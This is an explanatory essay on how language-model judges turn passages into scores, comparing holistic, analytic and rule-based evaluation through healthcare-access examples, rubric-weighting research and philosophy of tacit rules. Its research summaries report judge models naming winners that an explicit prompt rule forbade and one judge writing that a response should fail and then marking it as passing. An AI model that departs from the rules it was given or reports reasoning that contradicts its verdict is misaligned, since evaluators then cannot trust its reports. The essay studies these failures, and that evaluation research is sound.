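# Holistic and rule-based evaluation by language models, and the claim that concepts are distributed activation patterns

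## How a language model turns a passage into a score

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies and researchers use these models to grade writing as well as to produce it. They give the model a text, ask for a rating from 1 to 5, and treat the digit it returns as a measurement. A model used this way is called a judge model. Judge models now grade news summaries, chatbot answers and, in *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), corporate climate disclosures.

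A common explanation of how language models score a passage is that they judge the text as a whole and apply no explicit rule, because they hold concepts such as access to healthcare as patterns of activity across many internal units. This explanation combines a claim about method with claims about what the network contains and how it uses those contents. Holistic evaluation, the method, means giving one overall verdict on a text, with no stated procedure for combining separate criteria. Knowing how a model turns a passage into a digit helps show which of these claims are true.

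Suppose a prompt asks a judge model to rate, from 1 to 5, how good the access to healthcare is that a short passage describes, and to answer with a single digit. The passages are these:

- Passage A: "The county clinic sees anyone, charges nothing and opens on Sundays."
- Passage B: "The nearest doctor is three hours away and the bus has stopped."
- Passage C: "The hospital won an award for its new healthcare building."
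- Passage D: "Insurance covers the operation, but no surgeon in the state accepts it."

Most readers would put A near the top of the scale and B near the bottom. D needs a second reading because its first half sounds like good news but its second half negates it. C is about healthcare but doesn't say whether anyone can get it.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, a fixed procedure for cutting up text, first splits the entire prompt, including the instructions and the passage, into tokens. These are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks, and each has a number in the model's vocabulary. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used prompts of about 1,800 tokens each to rate news summaries, with most of the tokens coming from the news article. Passage A with a short instruction would need far fewer.

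Each token number picks out one row of a large table of learned numbers. The row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It has 5,376 numbers in Gemma 3 and 5,120 in Qwen 3.5, the two judge models that Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. At this point the vector depends only on the token, so the word "operation" in passage D starts with the same vector that it would have in a sentence about an army.

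What follows is arithmetic on these vectors, layer after layer. Gemma 3 has 62 layers and Qwen 3.5 has 64. A layer consists of two blocks, an attention block and then an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network"). Neither block replaces the vector at a position. Each calculates a new vector of the same length and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream, and the name has stuck. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, the update at one token position is

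h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. In a model with 62 layers, the last vector is therefore a sum of 125 vectors: the one from the table, plus two from every layer. The individual numbers that arise along the way for a given input are activations. A prompt of 1,800 tokens produces about 600 million of them in Gemma 3's residual stream alone, if one counts the state after each layer.

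Attention blocks move information between positions. Each contains a number of heads that work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into steps. The head calculates a "value" vector from the residual stream at every position it can draw on. It then mixes these into a weighted average, in which the weights are positive and sum to one, and which depends on how well each source position matches the position doing the drawing. Finally it transforms the mixture and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination. For a destination i and sources j:

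output(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) · W_V · x(j)

Here x(j) is the vector at position j, A(i, j) is the weight, and W_V and W_O are matrices that training has fixed. In passage D, a head that gave a large weight to "Insurance" when working at the position of "it" would carry information about insurance to that position. Without some such transfer, the network could not connect the surgeons' refusal with the thing they refuse. (This illustrates what attention makes possible. Nobody has traced this sentence through a particular model.)

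The MLP block processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, which typically produces four times as many numbers as the residual stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. An attention head can use information from the current position and all earlier ones, but not from later ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026).

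Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the order of the passage and the criterion matters for judging. If the criterion comes after the passage, the activations over the passage are the same whatever the criterion is, and the network can only select from them afterwards. If the criterion comes first, as it did in the prompts of Haldar and colleagues, it can affect how the model processes the passage. In both cases, the model calculates its next token from the vector at the last position of the prompt, so information from "the bus has stopped" can affect the rating only if attention carries it to that position.

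Some new language models don't keep a single running total. The models in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) carry four residual streams side by side. Most of the judge models whose internals interpretability researchers have studied so far have only one stream, so this section uses the simpler description.

### From the last vector to a rating

After the final layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. Because the multiplication is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from the blocks that wrote to the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) develops this decomposition, which makes it possible to examine which block raised or lowered a rating.

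A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Suppose that for one passage the results for the tokens "1" to "5" are in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 5. These sum to 20, so the probabilities are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25.

The model also assigns some probability to every other token in its vocabulary, such as "The" or "I", but a clear instruction reduces this to almost nothing. Narayanan checked that each digit was a single token in Qwen2.5 models of six sizes and found that the five digits together always received at least 0.9997 of the probability. Researchers rescale the five probabilities so that they sum to one. The model does not need to write anything, because one pass through its layers gives the whole distribution.

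Lombardo and colleagues examined how early in that pass the output takes shape. In eight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, they trained a separate linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that depth. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the model's eventual top token was already the leading candidate rose from 20% to 35%. The middle layers, 59% of the total on average, narrowed the set of candidates, and the last fifth put the top candidate into a form that the unembedding matrix picks up. They used ordinary text, though, and a digit that sums up a passage may well develop at different layers from the next word of a web page.

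There are several ways to get one score out of five probabilities. The simplest is to take the likeliest digit, here 4. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, proposed the expected score instead, which is the sum of each rating times its probability:

score = Σ r · P(r), for r = 1 to 5

= 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.25

= 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70

They found two problems with using plain digits as scores. On some tasks, models gave the same digit, often 3, nearly every time. Models also gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. The same probability-weighted sum also works on longer scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it for ratings from 0 to 100, where a 60% chance of "30" and a 40% chance of "40" give a score of 34.

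There is fairly good evidence that the average is the better choice. In G-Eval, weighting improved the results only slightly. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rank correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.514 with weighting and 0.502 without. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) made a much broader comparison, in which judges had to identify the response that people preferred. The mean beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 cases, partly because of ties. On a nine-point scale, the most likely rating from the small model Llama-3.1-8B was the same for both responses 35% of the time, and the mean still picked the preferred response in 69% of those ties. Probability weighting also improved the separation between companies on a climate "A List" and the rest in *Judging It, Washing It*.

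The average doesn't show how widely the probability is spread across the ratings. A probability of 0.3 on "3" and 0.7 on "4" also gives 3.70, and *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses exactly this pair to represent a true score of 3.7. That distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.46, while the one worked out above has a standard deviation of 1.10, with some probability on every rating from terrible to excellent. The difference could be of interest for a passage like D, whose halves pull the rating in opposite directions.

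The number also depends on how the judge is prompted. Wang and colleagues found that the distribution became narrower when a judge wrote out its reasoning before the rating. For GPT-4o scoring one response at a time, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where only the answer format changed. Gemma 3 rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The term *reported score* will therefore mean the rating that a judge model outputs under a given prompt and convention. One such convention, used by Haldar and colleagues, is to round the expected score to the nearest whole number, which would turn 3.70 into 4.

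### What a simple rule does with the same passages

A simple, explicit rule could also rate a passage on access to healthcare. For example, it could give one point for each of these six words that occurs in the passage: clinic, doctor, hospital, surgeon, insurance and healthcare. Passage A gets 1 for "clinic" and B gets 1 for "doctor". C gets 2, for "hospital" and "healthcare", and D gets 2, for "insurance" and "surgeon". The rule ranks the passages about the prize-winning building and the useless insurance highest, and it gives the free clinic the same score as the doctor whom nobody can reach.

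The rule measures how much a passage is about healthcare, not how easily people can get it. Adding words to the rule does not help much, because the same word can indicate good or poor access depending on the words around it. "Nothing" indicates good access in "charges nothing" but poor access in "offers nothing". Similarly, "no" indicates poor access in passage D but good access in "no waiting list". A longer rule that accounts for word combinations might do well on all four passages, so this rule's failure is not an argument against rules in general.

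Any better rule would have to specify what access consists of, which health researchers have studied for decades. In a 1981 paper in *Medical Care*, Penchansky and Thomas defined access as the fit between patients and the health care system and divided it into five dimensions. They tested this division on interviews about patient satisfaction, and the answers supported treating the five as distinct. The definitions below paraphrase the originals, which *What is Access?* by Reoch and Thomson quotes in full.

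| Dimension | What has to fit | In the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The amount and type of services, with the amount and type of need | D, on one reading: there is no surgeon whom this patient can use |
| Accessibility | The location of services, with where patients are and how they can travel | B: three hours away, no bus |
| Accommodation | Opening hours, appointments and walk-in arrangements, with what patients can manage | A: open on Sundays |
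| Affordability | Prices and providers' insurance requirements, with patients' income and insurance | A: no charge. D: insurance that no surgeon takes |
| Acceptability | The attitudes of patients and providers, with each other's characteristics | A: the clinic "sees anyone" |

Passage C does not appear in the table, so it is hard for any judge, human or machine, to score. A scale from 1 to 5 has no option for "cannot be determined from the passage". One rater might choose 3 and another 1 without either misreading it.

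Passage D's problem technically fits the definition of affordability, since the providers' insurance requirements do not match the patient's insurance, but most people would probably describe it as a lack of surgeons. Overall access is also not simply the sum of the five dimensions. *Access to primary healthcare services and associated factors in urban slums*, a study of Nairobi, describes them as a chain "no stronger than its weakest link". On that view, B would still get a low rating even if the distant doctor worked for free.

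Researchers disagree about what belongs on this list. Saurman (2016), in *Improving access*, argues for a sixth dimension, awareness, and Reoch and Thomson, who write about services of all kinds, arrive at eight. *Patient-centred access to health care* lists a different five, including approachability and appropriateness, and pairs each with an ability of the patient, such as the ability to pay. A model that "has the concept" of access could therefore represent it as one overall quantity or as a handful of partly separate ones, or it could represent only the parts that texts mention most.

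### Four premises

The claim that a judge model evaluates holistically because its concepts are distributed patterns comes apart into four statements:

1. The model applies no explicit rule when it rates the passage.
2. The model contains something that stands for the concept, here access to healthcare.
3. That something extends over many units of the network.
4. That something produces the verdict.

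Each of these needs its own evidence. The wording of the prompt is poor evidence that the network uses no rule. Even if the user supplies no rubric (a written list of criteria), the network might still produce its digit by something close to counting words. Sensible ratings for A to D would exclude the six-word rule, but many other rules would remain possible.

Finding an activation that goes up for passage A and down for passage B is not enough to show that the model represents access, because the activation might track cheerful wording or the absence of a price. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) address the more general objection that any system that predicts text well will have internal quantities that correlate with things in the world, and that correlation alone does not make such a quantity a representation. Following other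 philosophers, they also require that the quantity play a causal part in the model's behavior and help explain its success.

A concept is distributed if it exists as a pattern over many units that also take part in other patterns. The length of the vectors proves little about this, because a single one of the 5,376 numbers could carry all the model's information about access while the others encoded grammar, topic and tone. Testing whether the concept is distributed requires finding out how many units carry it and what else those units do.

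A pattern can be present in a model's activations without having much effect on the rating. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of their two judge models, and in most comparisons the classifiers agreed with expert ratings better than the models' own reported scores did. The activations held information about quality that was missing from the reported scores. To show that a pattern for access produces the rating of passage D, a researcher would have to alter the pattern while the model runs and check whether the probabilities of the five digits change.

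## Judging by criteria and judging the text as a whole

Long before language models, examiners had to choose between giving one overall grade and several separate ones. The problem with overall grades is that readers value different things. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) collected grades on 300 papers by college freshmen from 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader. Five "schools of thought" among the readers accounted for most of the systematic differences.

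Examining bodies tried two remedies for this kind of disagreement. One was to train readers together on sample papers until their overall grades came close enough. The other was to have readers score several traits of the writing separately and add up the scores, which is how a scale named after Diederich works. The terms that people now use for judge models come from this work:

- In *holistic evaluation*, the reader gives one overall verdict. The reader may have a list of criteria and think about each one, as long as no formula turns them into the final score.
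- In *analytic evaluation*, the reader gives one score per criterion.
- In *rule-based evaluation*, stated conditions and a stated way of combining them fix the verdict.

Analytic evaluation need not be rule-based. Jönsson and Balan, in *Agreement Between Different Grading Models*, describe an analytic model in which teachers grade each assignment and then use these grades to inform their decision on the final one, so the last step is still a judgment. Combining scores by a fixed rule also doesn't remove judgment from the scores themselves. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model grade research plans against ten requirements. The model counts a requirement as met only if it finds no violation of seven general guidelines in the relevant part of the plan, and the score is the fraction of requirements met. The calculation is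 fixed, but one of the guidelines is "No overlooked flaws", and no further condition specifies when a plan has overlooked a flaw.

Papers on judge models sometimes include a claim about the model's inner process in their definition of holistic evaluation. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) describes it as producing a single overall score or preference "through intuitive judgment". A reader can confirm from the output that there is a single score, but not that the process behind it was intuitive.

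### Four places where a rule can be

A crude rule for rating access to healthcare is to give a passage 1 if it reports a barrier to care and 5 if it doesn't. Passage A, about the free clinic, gets a 5. Passages B (the distant doctor) and D (the insurance that no surgeon accepts) get a 1. Passage C, about the prize-winning building, also gets a 5, because it reports no barrier.

A user can put this rule in the prompt. Everyone can then read it and check the four ratings against it, but the model may not apply it.

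The rule can also appear in the reasoning a model writes before its rating, even when the user supplied no rule. Suppose the prompt asks only for a number. The model might write that no surgeon accepts the insurance in D, that this is a barrier, and that the rating is therefore 1. It might treat the missing bus in B the same way, find no barrier in A or C, and give both a 5.

A judge model's written reasoning can contradict its verdict. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested judge models on a criterion that a chatbot's response meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. When given a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) require an explanation for every verdict in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, but warn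 that such explanations are rationalizations after the fact.

A third possibility is that the network computes the rule without writing anything down. Some of its activations might be high for B and D, low for A and C, and shift probability from "5" to "1". Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, told some judges not to break an answer into separate claims, and noted that such an instruction "constrains what the judge writes, not what it computes".

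Finally, the rule may exist only in an outsider's description of the model's behavior. An observer who sees the ratings 5, 1, 5 and 1 can summarize them with the barrier rule. But a rule that gives 1 to any passage of twelve words or more fits them just as well, because B and D have twelve words each, while A has eleven and C has ten. More passages would soon distinguish the two rules, but even a rule that fits every passage so far need not match anything inside the network. The same is true of weights that a researcher fits to a judge's verdicts.

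People who say that a judge model works "without explicit rules" usually mean that the prompt contained none. The model's written reasoning or internal computation may still contain a rule, and a simple rule may still predict its ratings.

### Why a rubric is not yet a rule

Suppose the prompt does contain a rubric, such as the five dimensions of access that Penchansky and Thomas proposed. In the everyday sense of the words, the operation in passage D is affordable, because insurance covers it, but unavailable, because no surgeon will do it on those terms. To rate D with this rubric, someone must first decide how much each dimension matters.

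*Autorubric* closes this gap with weights. In the simplest case, where all weights are positive and every criterion is either met or not, the score is

score = Σ w(i) · v(i) / Σ w(i)

where w(i) is the weight of criterion i, and v(i) is 1 if the text meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Take only the two dimensions on which D gives clear information, and let w be affordability's share of the total weight. D's score is then simply w. Stretched to a scale from 1 to 5, it becomes 1 + 4w, so D gets a 2 if affordability has a quarter of the weight, a 3 if it has half and a 4 if it has three quarters. All three ratings are compatible with the same list of criteria and the same reading of the passage.

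Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, turned this observation into a test of whether a rubric supports a verdict. Their opening example has two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" The longer answer offers walking and the bus and mentions the cost. The shorter one recommends a single option. Each meets two of the four criteria:

| Criterion | Longer answer | Shorter answer | First weighting | Second weighting |
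|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, the longer answer wins 0.70 (0.35 + 0.35) to 0.30. Under the second, the shorter answer wins by the same margin. The rubric permits both weightings and any between them, so it doesn't determine a winner, even though nobody disputes the scores in the table.

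The general version works with differences. For each criterion k, let x(k) be the first text's score minus the second's. The overall difference under a weighting w is

u(w) = Σ w(k) · x(k)

The weights are never negative and sum to one, and whoever writes the rubric can limit them further. Pan and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest values of u over all permitted weightings. The rubric supports a verdict for the first text if the lowest value is above zero, for the second if the highest is below zero, and for neither otherwise. For the travel answers, u runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither answer. If a judge names a winner in such a case without declaring the extra premise this requires, Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion".

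We can apply this to passage D by comparing it with its mirror image, "Several surgeons have free appointments, but no insurance covers the operation." D is better on affordability (+1) and worse on availability (−1), so u = w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, where w is again the weight of affordability. If any weighting is allowed, u can be anything from −1 to +1, and neither passage wins under every weighting. If a health department declares that availability must have at least 60% of the weight, then w is at most 0.4, u lies between −1 and −0.2, and the mirror image wins under every permitted weighting. This result depends on the department's requirement, which is on record. Tightening the limits can settle open cases, but it can never reverse a verdict that the wider limits already supported.

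Many comparisons need no such premise. Passage A describes care that is both free and open to anyone, so it beats D on availability and is no worse on affordability. A wins as long as availability has some weight. One text dominates another if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Dominance settled 78% of 30,425 comparisons between chatbot responses that people had scored on four criteria. Pan and colleagues then required each criterion to have between 20% and 40% of the weight, which settled another 2.5%. These extra verdicts contradicted people's overall preferences in 3.9% of cases, compared with 0.9% for dominance.

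Some ways of combining criteria don't use weights. On the "weakest link" view of access in the Nairobi study, D gets the lowest rating because it fails completely on one dimension, and affordability cannot make up for that. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes and strict priorities of this kind need their own rules. A rubric without a combining rule therefore leaves open both the type of rule and the numbers in it.

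### How judge models handle conflicting criteria

The same researchers built TradeoffBench to find out what judge models do in such cases. A program generates simple questions, such as which of 66 and 11 is larger, and pairs of answers to them. It checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers are correct, but one leaves out a supporting fact and the other is too long. The main test has 4,200 pairs. In 2,566 of them, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the answers are equal on all five criteria. The remaining 1,345 are conflicts, in which each answer is better on at least one criterion.

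A judge could fail on such pairs by misreading the answers, so the most tightly controlled version leaves the answers out. The model sees only five labels, one per criterion, each showing which answer is better or that the two are tied. The prompt contains a complete rule. The model must choose an answer that dominates, respond "equal" if all five labels are ties, and respond "underdetermined" if the criteria conflict. It must not infer weights or priorities, or go by the majority of criteria.

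Six open-weight models answered without written reasoning. All six got every dominance and equality case right, so they could parse the labels and produce the right kinds of answer. In 9% to 81% of conflict cases, they picked a winner that the rule did not allow. The researchers then swapped the two answers' positions to see which answers the models would still pick.

| Model | Unsupported picks in 1,345 conflicts | Same answer picked after the swap |
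|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 |

All 577 picks in the last column went to the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the majority rule the researchers had forbidden. In 518 of the conflicts, each answer was better on the same number of criteria, and no pick stayed the same after the swap.

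The 577 support only a limited conclusion. They are about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported picks, and in the other three quarters the order of the answers made a difference. Mistral-Small picked a majority winner 119 times in the original order and 129 times in the swapped one, but only when that answer came first, so none of these picks was the same in both orders. A majority rule describes its picks only if a condition about position is added. Pan and colleagues caution that the pattern describes output and does not identify an internal weighting mechanism. The networks may count criteria, or they may do something else that usually favors the same answer. Still, the experiment clearly separates two of the four places, because the prompt contained one rule and a different rule fits the stable part of the behavior.

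Written reasoning almost eliminated the violations. The researchers ran three models with their reasoning modes switched on and tested every combination of five labels, 180 of which are conflicts, in several encodings and in both orders. Out of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, 2 broke the rule. The models also got all the dominance and equality cases right, so they weren't answering "underdetermined" every time. Their outputs grew from about 17 tokens to between 293 and 1,511 at the longest. The experiment compared two settings of each model, so it doesn't establish how the reasoning helped.

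A model cannot work out through better reasoning how to weigh conflicting criteria if the prompt doesn't specify the trade-off. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was given the full text of the answers and the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of 400 conflict cases. When the prompt left the trade-off unspecified, it named a winner in 176 of those cases. Its own scores on the separate criteria showed a conflict every time, and in 119 of the 176 cases it didn't mention any premise that would justify the choice.

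Following the rule doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. For 23 pairs of real chatbot responses, four human raters had agreed on every criterion, and the criteria conflicted. With the explicit rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. It had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which differed from the raters' scores. People's scores also differ from one another's. When the researchers applied the dominance rule to a rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, compared with 28.8% when they used the average scores of the other three raters. In these data, whose criterion scores were used mattered far more than any fault in how the rule combined them.

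### One score or several

The evidence on whether separate criteria improve grading has been mixed from the start. In *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading of the American History Advanced Placement Examination*, Coffman and Kurfman (1966) had four readers grade answers to one exam question, using both a single score and three scores. They found no definite difference in reliability between the methods. The readers did differ in their standards, and individual readers' standards drifted during the grading.

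With language models, holistic scores seem at first to have an advantage. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open-weight models with human graders on three collections of essays. Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. These are the results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B:

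| Essays | Human scores | Names of traits and scale only | Full rubric text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (24,728) | One overall score | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS (8,487) | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE (6,482) | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |

Agreement was highest for the overall score. The full rubric text raised agreement on that score but lowered it on the separate traits. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other when given together.

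However, these numbers do not isolate the effect of holistic scoring, because the overall scores and the trait scores come from different essays. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, scored on a six-point scale, while the other two collections contain essays by learners of English, scored on a five-point scale. The results also differ greatly between traits. On ELLIPSE, with the short prompt, the model reached 0.566 for cohesion, close to its best result for overall quality, but only 0.203 for grammar, which it marked about a full point lower than people did. Much of the apparent weakness of analytic scoring here comes from the model's strict marking of grammar and conventions, and a fixed correction could remove part of it.

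Asking for separate scores also doesn't ensure that the judge assesses the criteria separately. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) examined essays by second-language writers and found that models' *overall* scores tracked human scores for single aspects about as well as the models' own scores for those aspects did, and sometimes better. A human rater showed the same pattern: the rater's overall scores had a correlation of 0.763 with the reference scores for complexity, compared with 0.737 for the rater's complexity scores. This may be partly because good writers tend to do well on every aspect, and partly because of the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the score on each criterion. A judge strongly affected by it could give passage A five high scores because of a pleasant first impression.

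The usual precaution is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, as *Autorubric* does by default. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared this with showing the judge the whole rubric at once, using 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion. They call the second method holistic, but the judge still returned one verdict per criterion, so both methods are analytic in the sense used here. Accuracy differed somewhat between the two methods, but the main conclusions did not. With both, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels wherever the criteria had graded levels.

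Agreement among judges is therefore a poor substitute for agreement with people, and Han and Kim showed that judges can be made to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance. A language model split each rubric into smaller criteria, and five judge models from three companies applied them to a set of practice texts. An editor model then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most and, for comparison, rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. The procedure used no human ratings.

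On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was also 0.074 higher than with the comparison rewrites, so the editor's choice of criteria mattered. Agreement with expert ratings did not change detectably (difference in rank correlation −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the success criteria set in advance.

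Han and Kim offer a plausible explanation. An editor that sees only the judges' disagreements has no information about how the human raters read an unclear criterion. Passage D would be a typical case, since its problem can count as one of affordability or of availability. A rewritten rubric that assigns it to one of the two would make the judges agree, even if health researchers would assign it to the other.

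Separate criteria have a clearer advantage when someone wants to check a verdict. *SESSE* (2026) objects that a single holistic choice merges every dimension of quality, so nobody can locate the reason when two judges disagree. Two judges who rate D at 2 and 4 might have read it differently, or they might have read it the same way and weighted the criteria differently. If both recorded "affordability met, availability not met", that would show the difference was in the weighting. But such a record contains only outputs. As the case of the follow-up questions showed, it may not match the reasoning written next to it, and it need not match the computation that produced the verdict.

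Judges can also miss things when they break a judgment into parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey otherwise favorable to rubrics, mentions this risk and cites Zhang, who ran the most direct comparison. Judges had to decide whether a reference text fully, partly or not at all supported an answer, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported. The judges either listed the claims in the answer and checked each one, listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered them, or gave an overall verdict using a rubric that mentioned completeness. On questions with several correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.8% of the time when it listed the answer's claims, 97.5% when it listed the reference's claims, and 85.0% when it gave an overall verdict.

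The ranking of the methods changed with the task. On common misconceptions, where the error is in what the answer asserts, checking its claims one by one worked at least as well as the overall verdict for all four judge models. It also did better on 60 cases that Zhang labeled by hand with a looser standard of completeness. Listing the reference's claims scored high partly because the test's incomplete answers were built to contain exactly half of the reference's answers.

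Passage C shows the same difference on a small scale. A judge that goes through its claims finds nothing wrong with what it says about an award, a hospital and a new building, while a judge that goes through the five dimensions of access finds no information on any of them. *Autorubric* allows the verdict "cannot assess" for such cases, but the verdict still has to be converted into a number. If the user chooses to skip criteria that the judge cannot assess, C has no criteria left, and the formula assigns it a score of 0. Passage B also gets 0, because the only dimension it clearly describes is one on which it fails. The rule covers every case, but it gives the same score to a passage that describes terrible access and to one that doesn't describe access at all.

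The main argument for holistic judgment is that it can handle cases nobody anticipated. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued against fixing criteria in advance and for appraising student work as a whole. One group of college composition teachers, asked what they looked for in writing, named 124 criteria. Lists of the dimensions of access can also be incomplete. A clinic could be free, nearby, always open and welcoming to everyone, but nobody in the neighborhood might have heard of it. It would get full marks on a rubric with Penchansky and Thomas's five dimensions, because awareness is a sixth dimension, which Saurman proposed 35 years later. A holistic judge could lower the rating for that reason without a new rubric. But it could also lower the rating because the passage sounded gloomy, and the single-digit rating would not show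 which reason it had used.

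## Following a rule and behaving as a rule describes

The barrier rule and the twelve-word rule give passages A to D the same ratings, so the ratings alone can't show which rule a judge used, if either. Philosophers and linguists had the same problem with grammar. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two systems of English grammar, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that count the same sentences as correct. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old system, and boys at another learn it from the new one. They all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* every boy's speech, because both describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it.

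Quine held that a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, no grammar guides native speakers of English, although both grammars fit what they say. Fitting a rule requires only behaving as the rule describes, as falling bodies do with the law of falling bodies.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers argued for an intermediate case, in which speakers have one particular system of rules in mind but cannot state it. Quine was willing to consider this but asked what could count as evidence for it. If two systems allow the same sentences, speakers' verdicts on sentences cannot favor either. The evidence would have to come from other dispositions, such as accepting certain transformations of a sentence and rejecting others. A hidden rule in a judge model would also be an intermediate case, since the network does not look up a written rule. The model's ratings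 fit many rules, so they would not be enough to identify the hidden one.

### Davies's test for a tacit rule

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test for whether a system has tacit knowledge of a rule or merely conforms to it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains the test with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. Many different prompts depend on the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If a single component of the network helps to produce the answer to all of them, the network has tacit knowledge of that fact. Davies calls a process with such a common cause "causally systematic". If the network has instead memorized each prompt with its answer, every answer has its own cause, and the network merely conforms to the rule. A process is systematic only relative to a particular pattern in the cases, so it can pass the test for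 one rule and fail it for another.

Davies adds two conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for text. Inputs that belong together must also share a property that leads the system to process them in the same way.

A judge model passes the test for the barrier rule only if one component lowers the rating for the missing bus in passage B, for the surgeons' refusal in D, and for barriers in passages the model has never seen. If the missing bus and the refusal lower the rating through unrelated parts of the network, the rule only describes the model's behavior.

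Davies thought networks with distributed patterns would fail the test. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no fixed property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding replies that the test doesn't require an identical pattern. Language models give similar inputs similar vectors, which may be enough for the model to process them in the same way. Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed the weights of an MLP block so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to prompts with other wordings. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, for example, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Changing one entry in a list of memorized prompts would not have had this effect.

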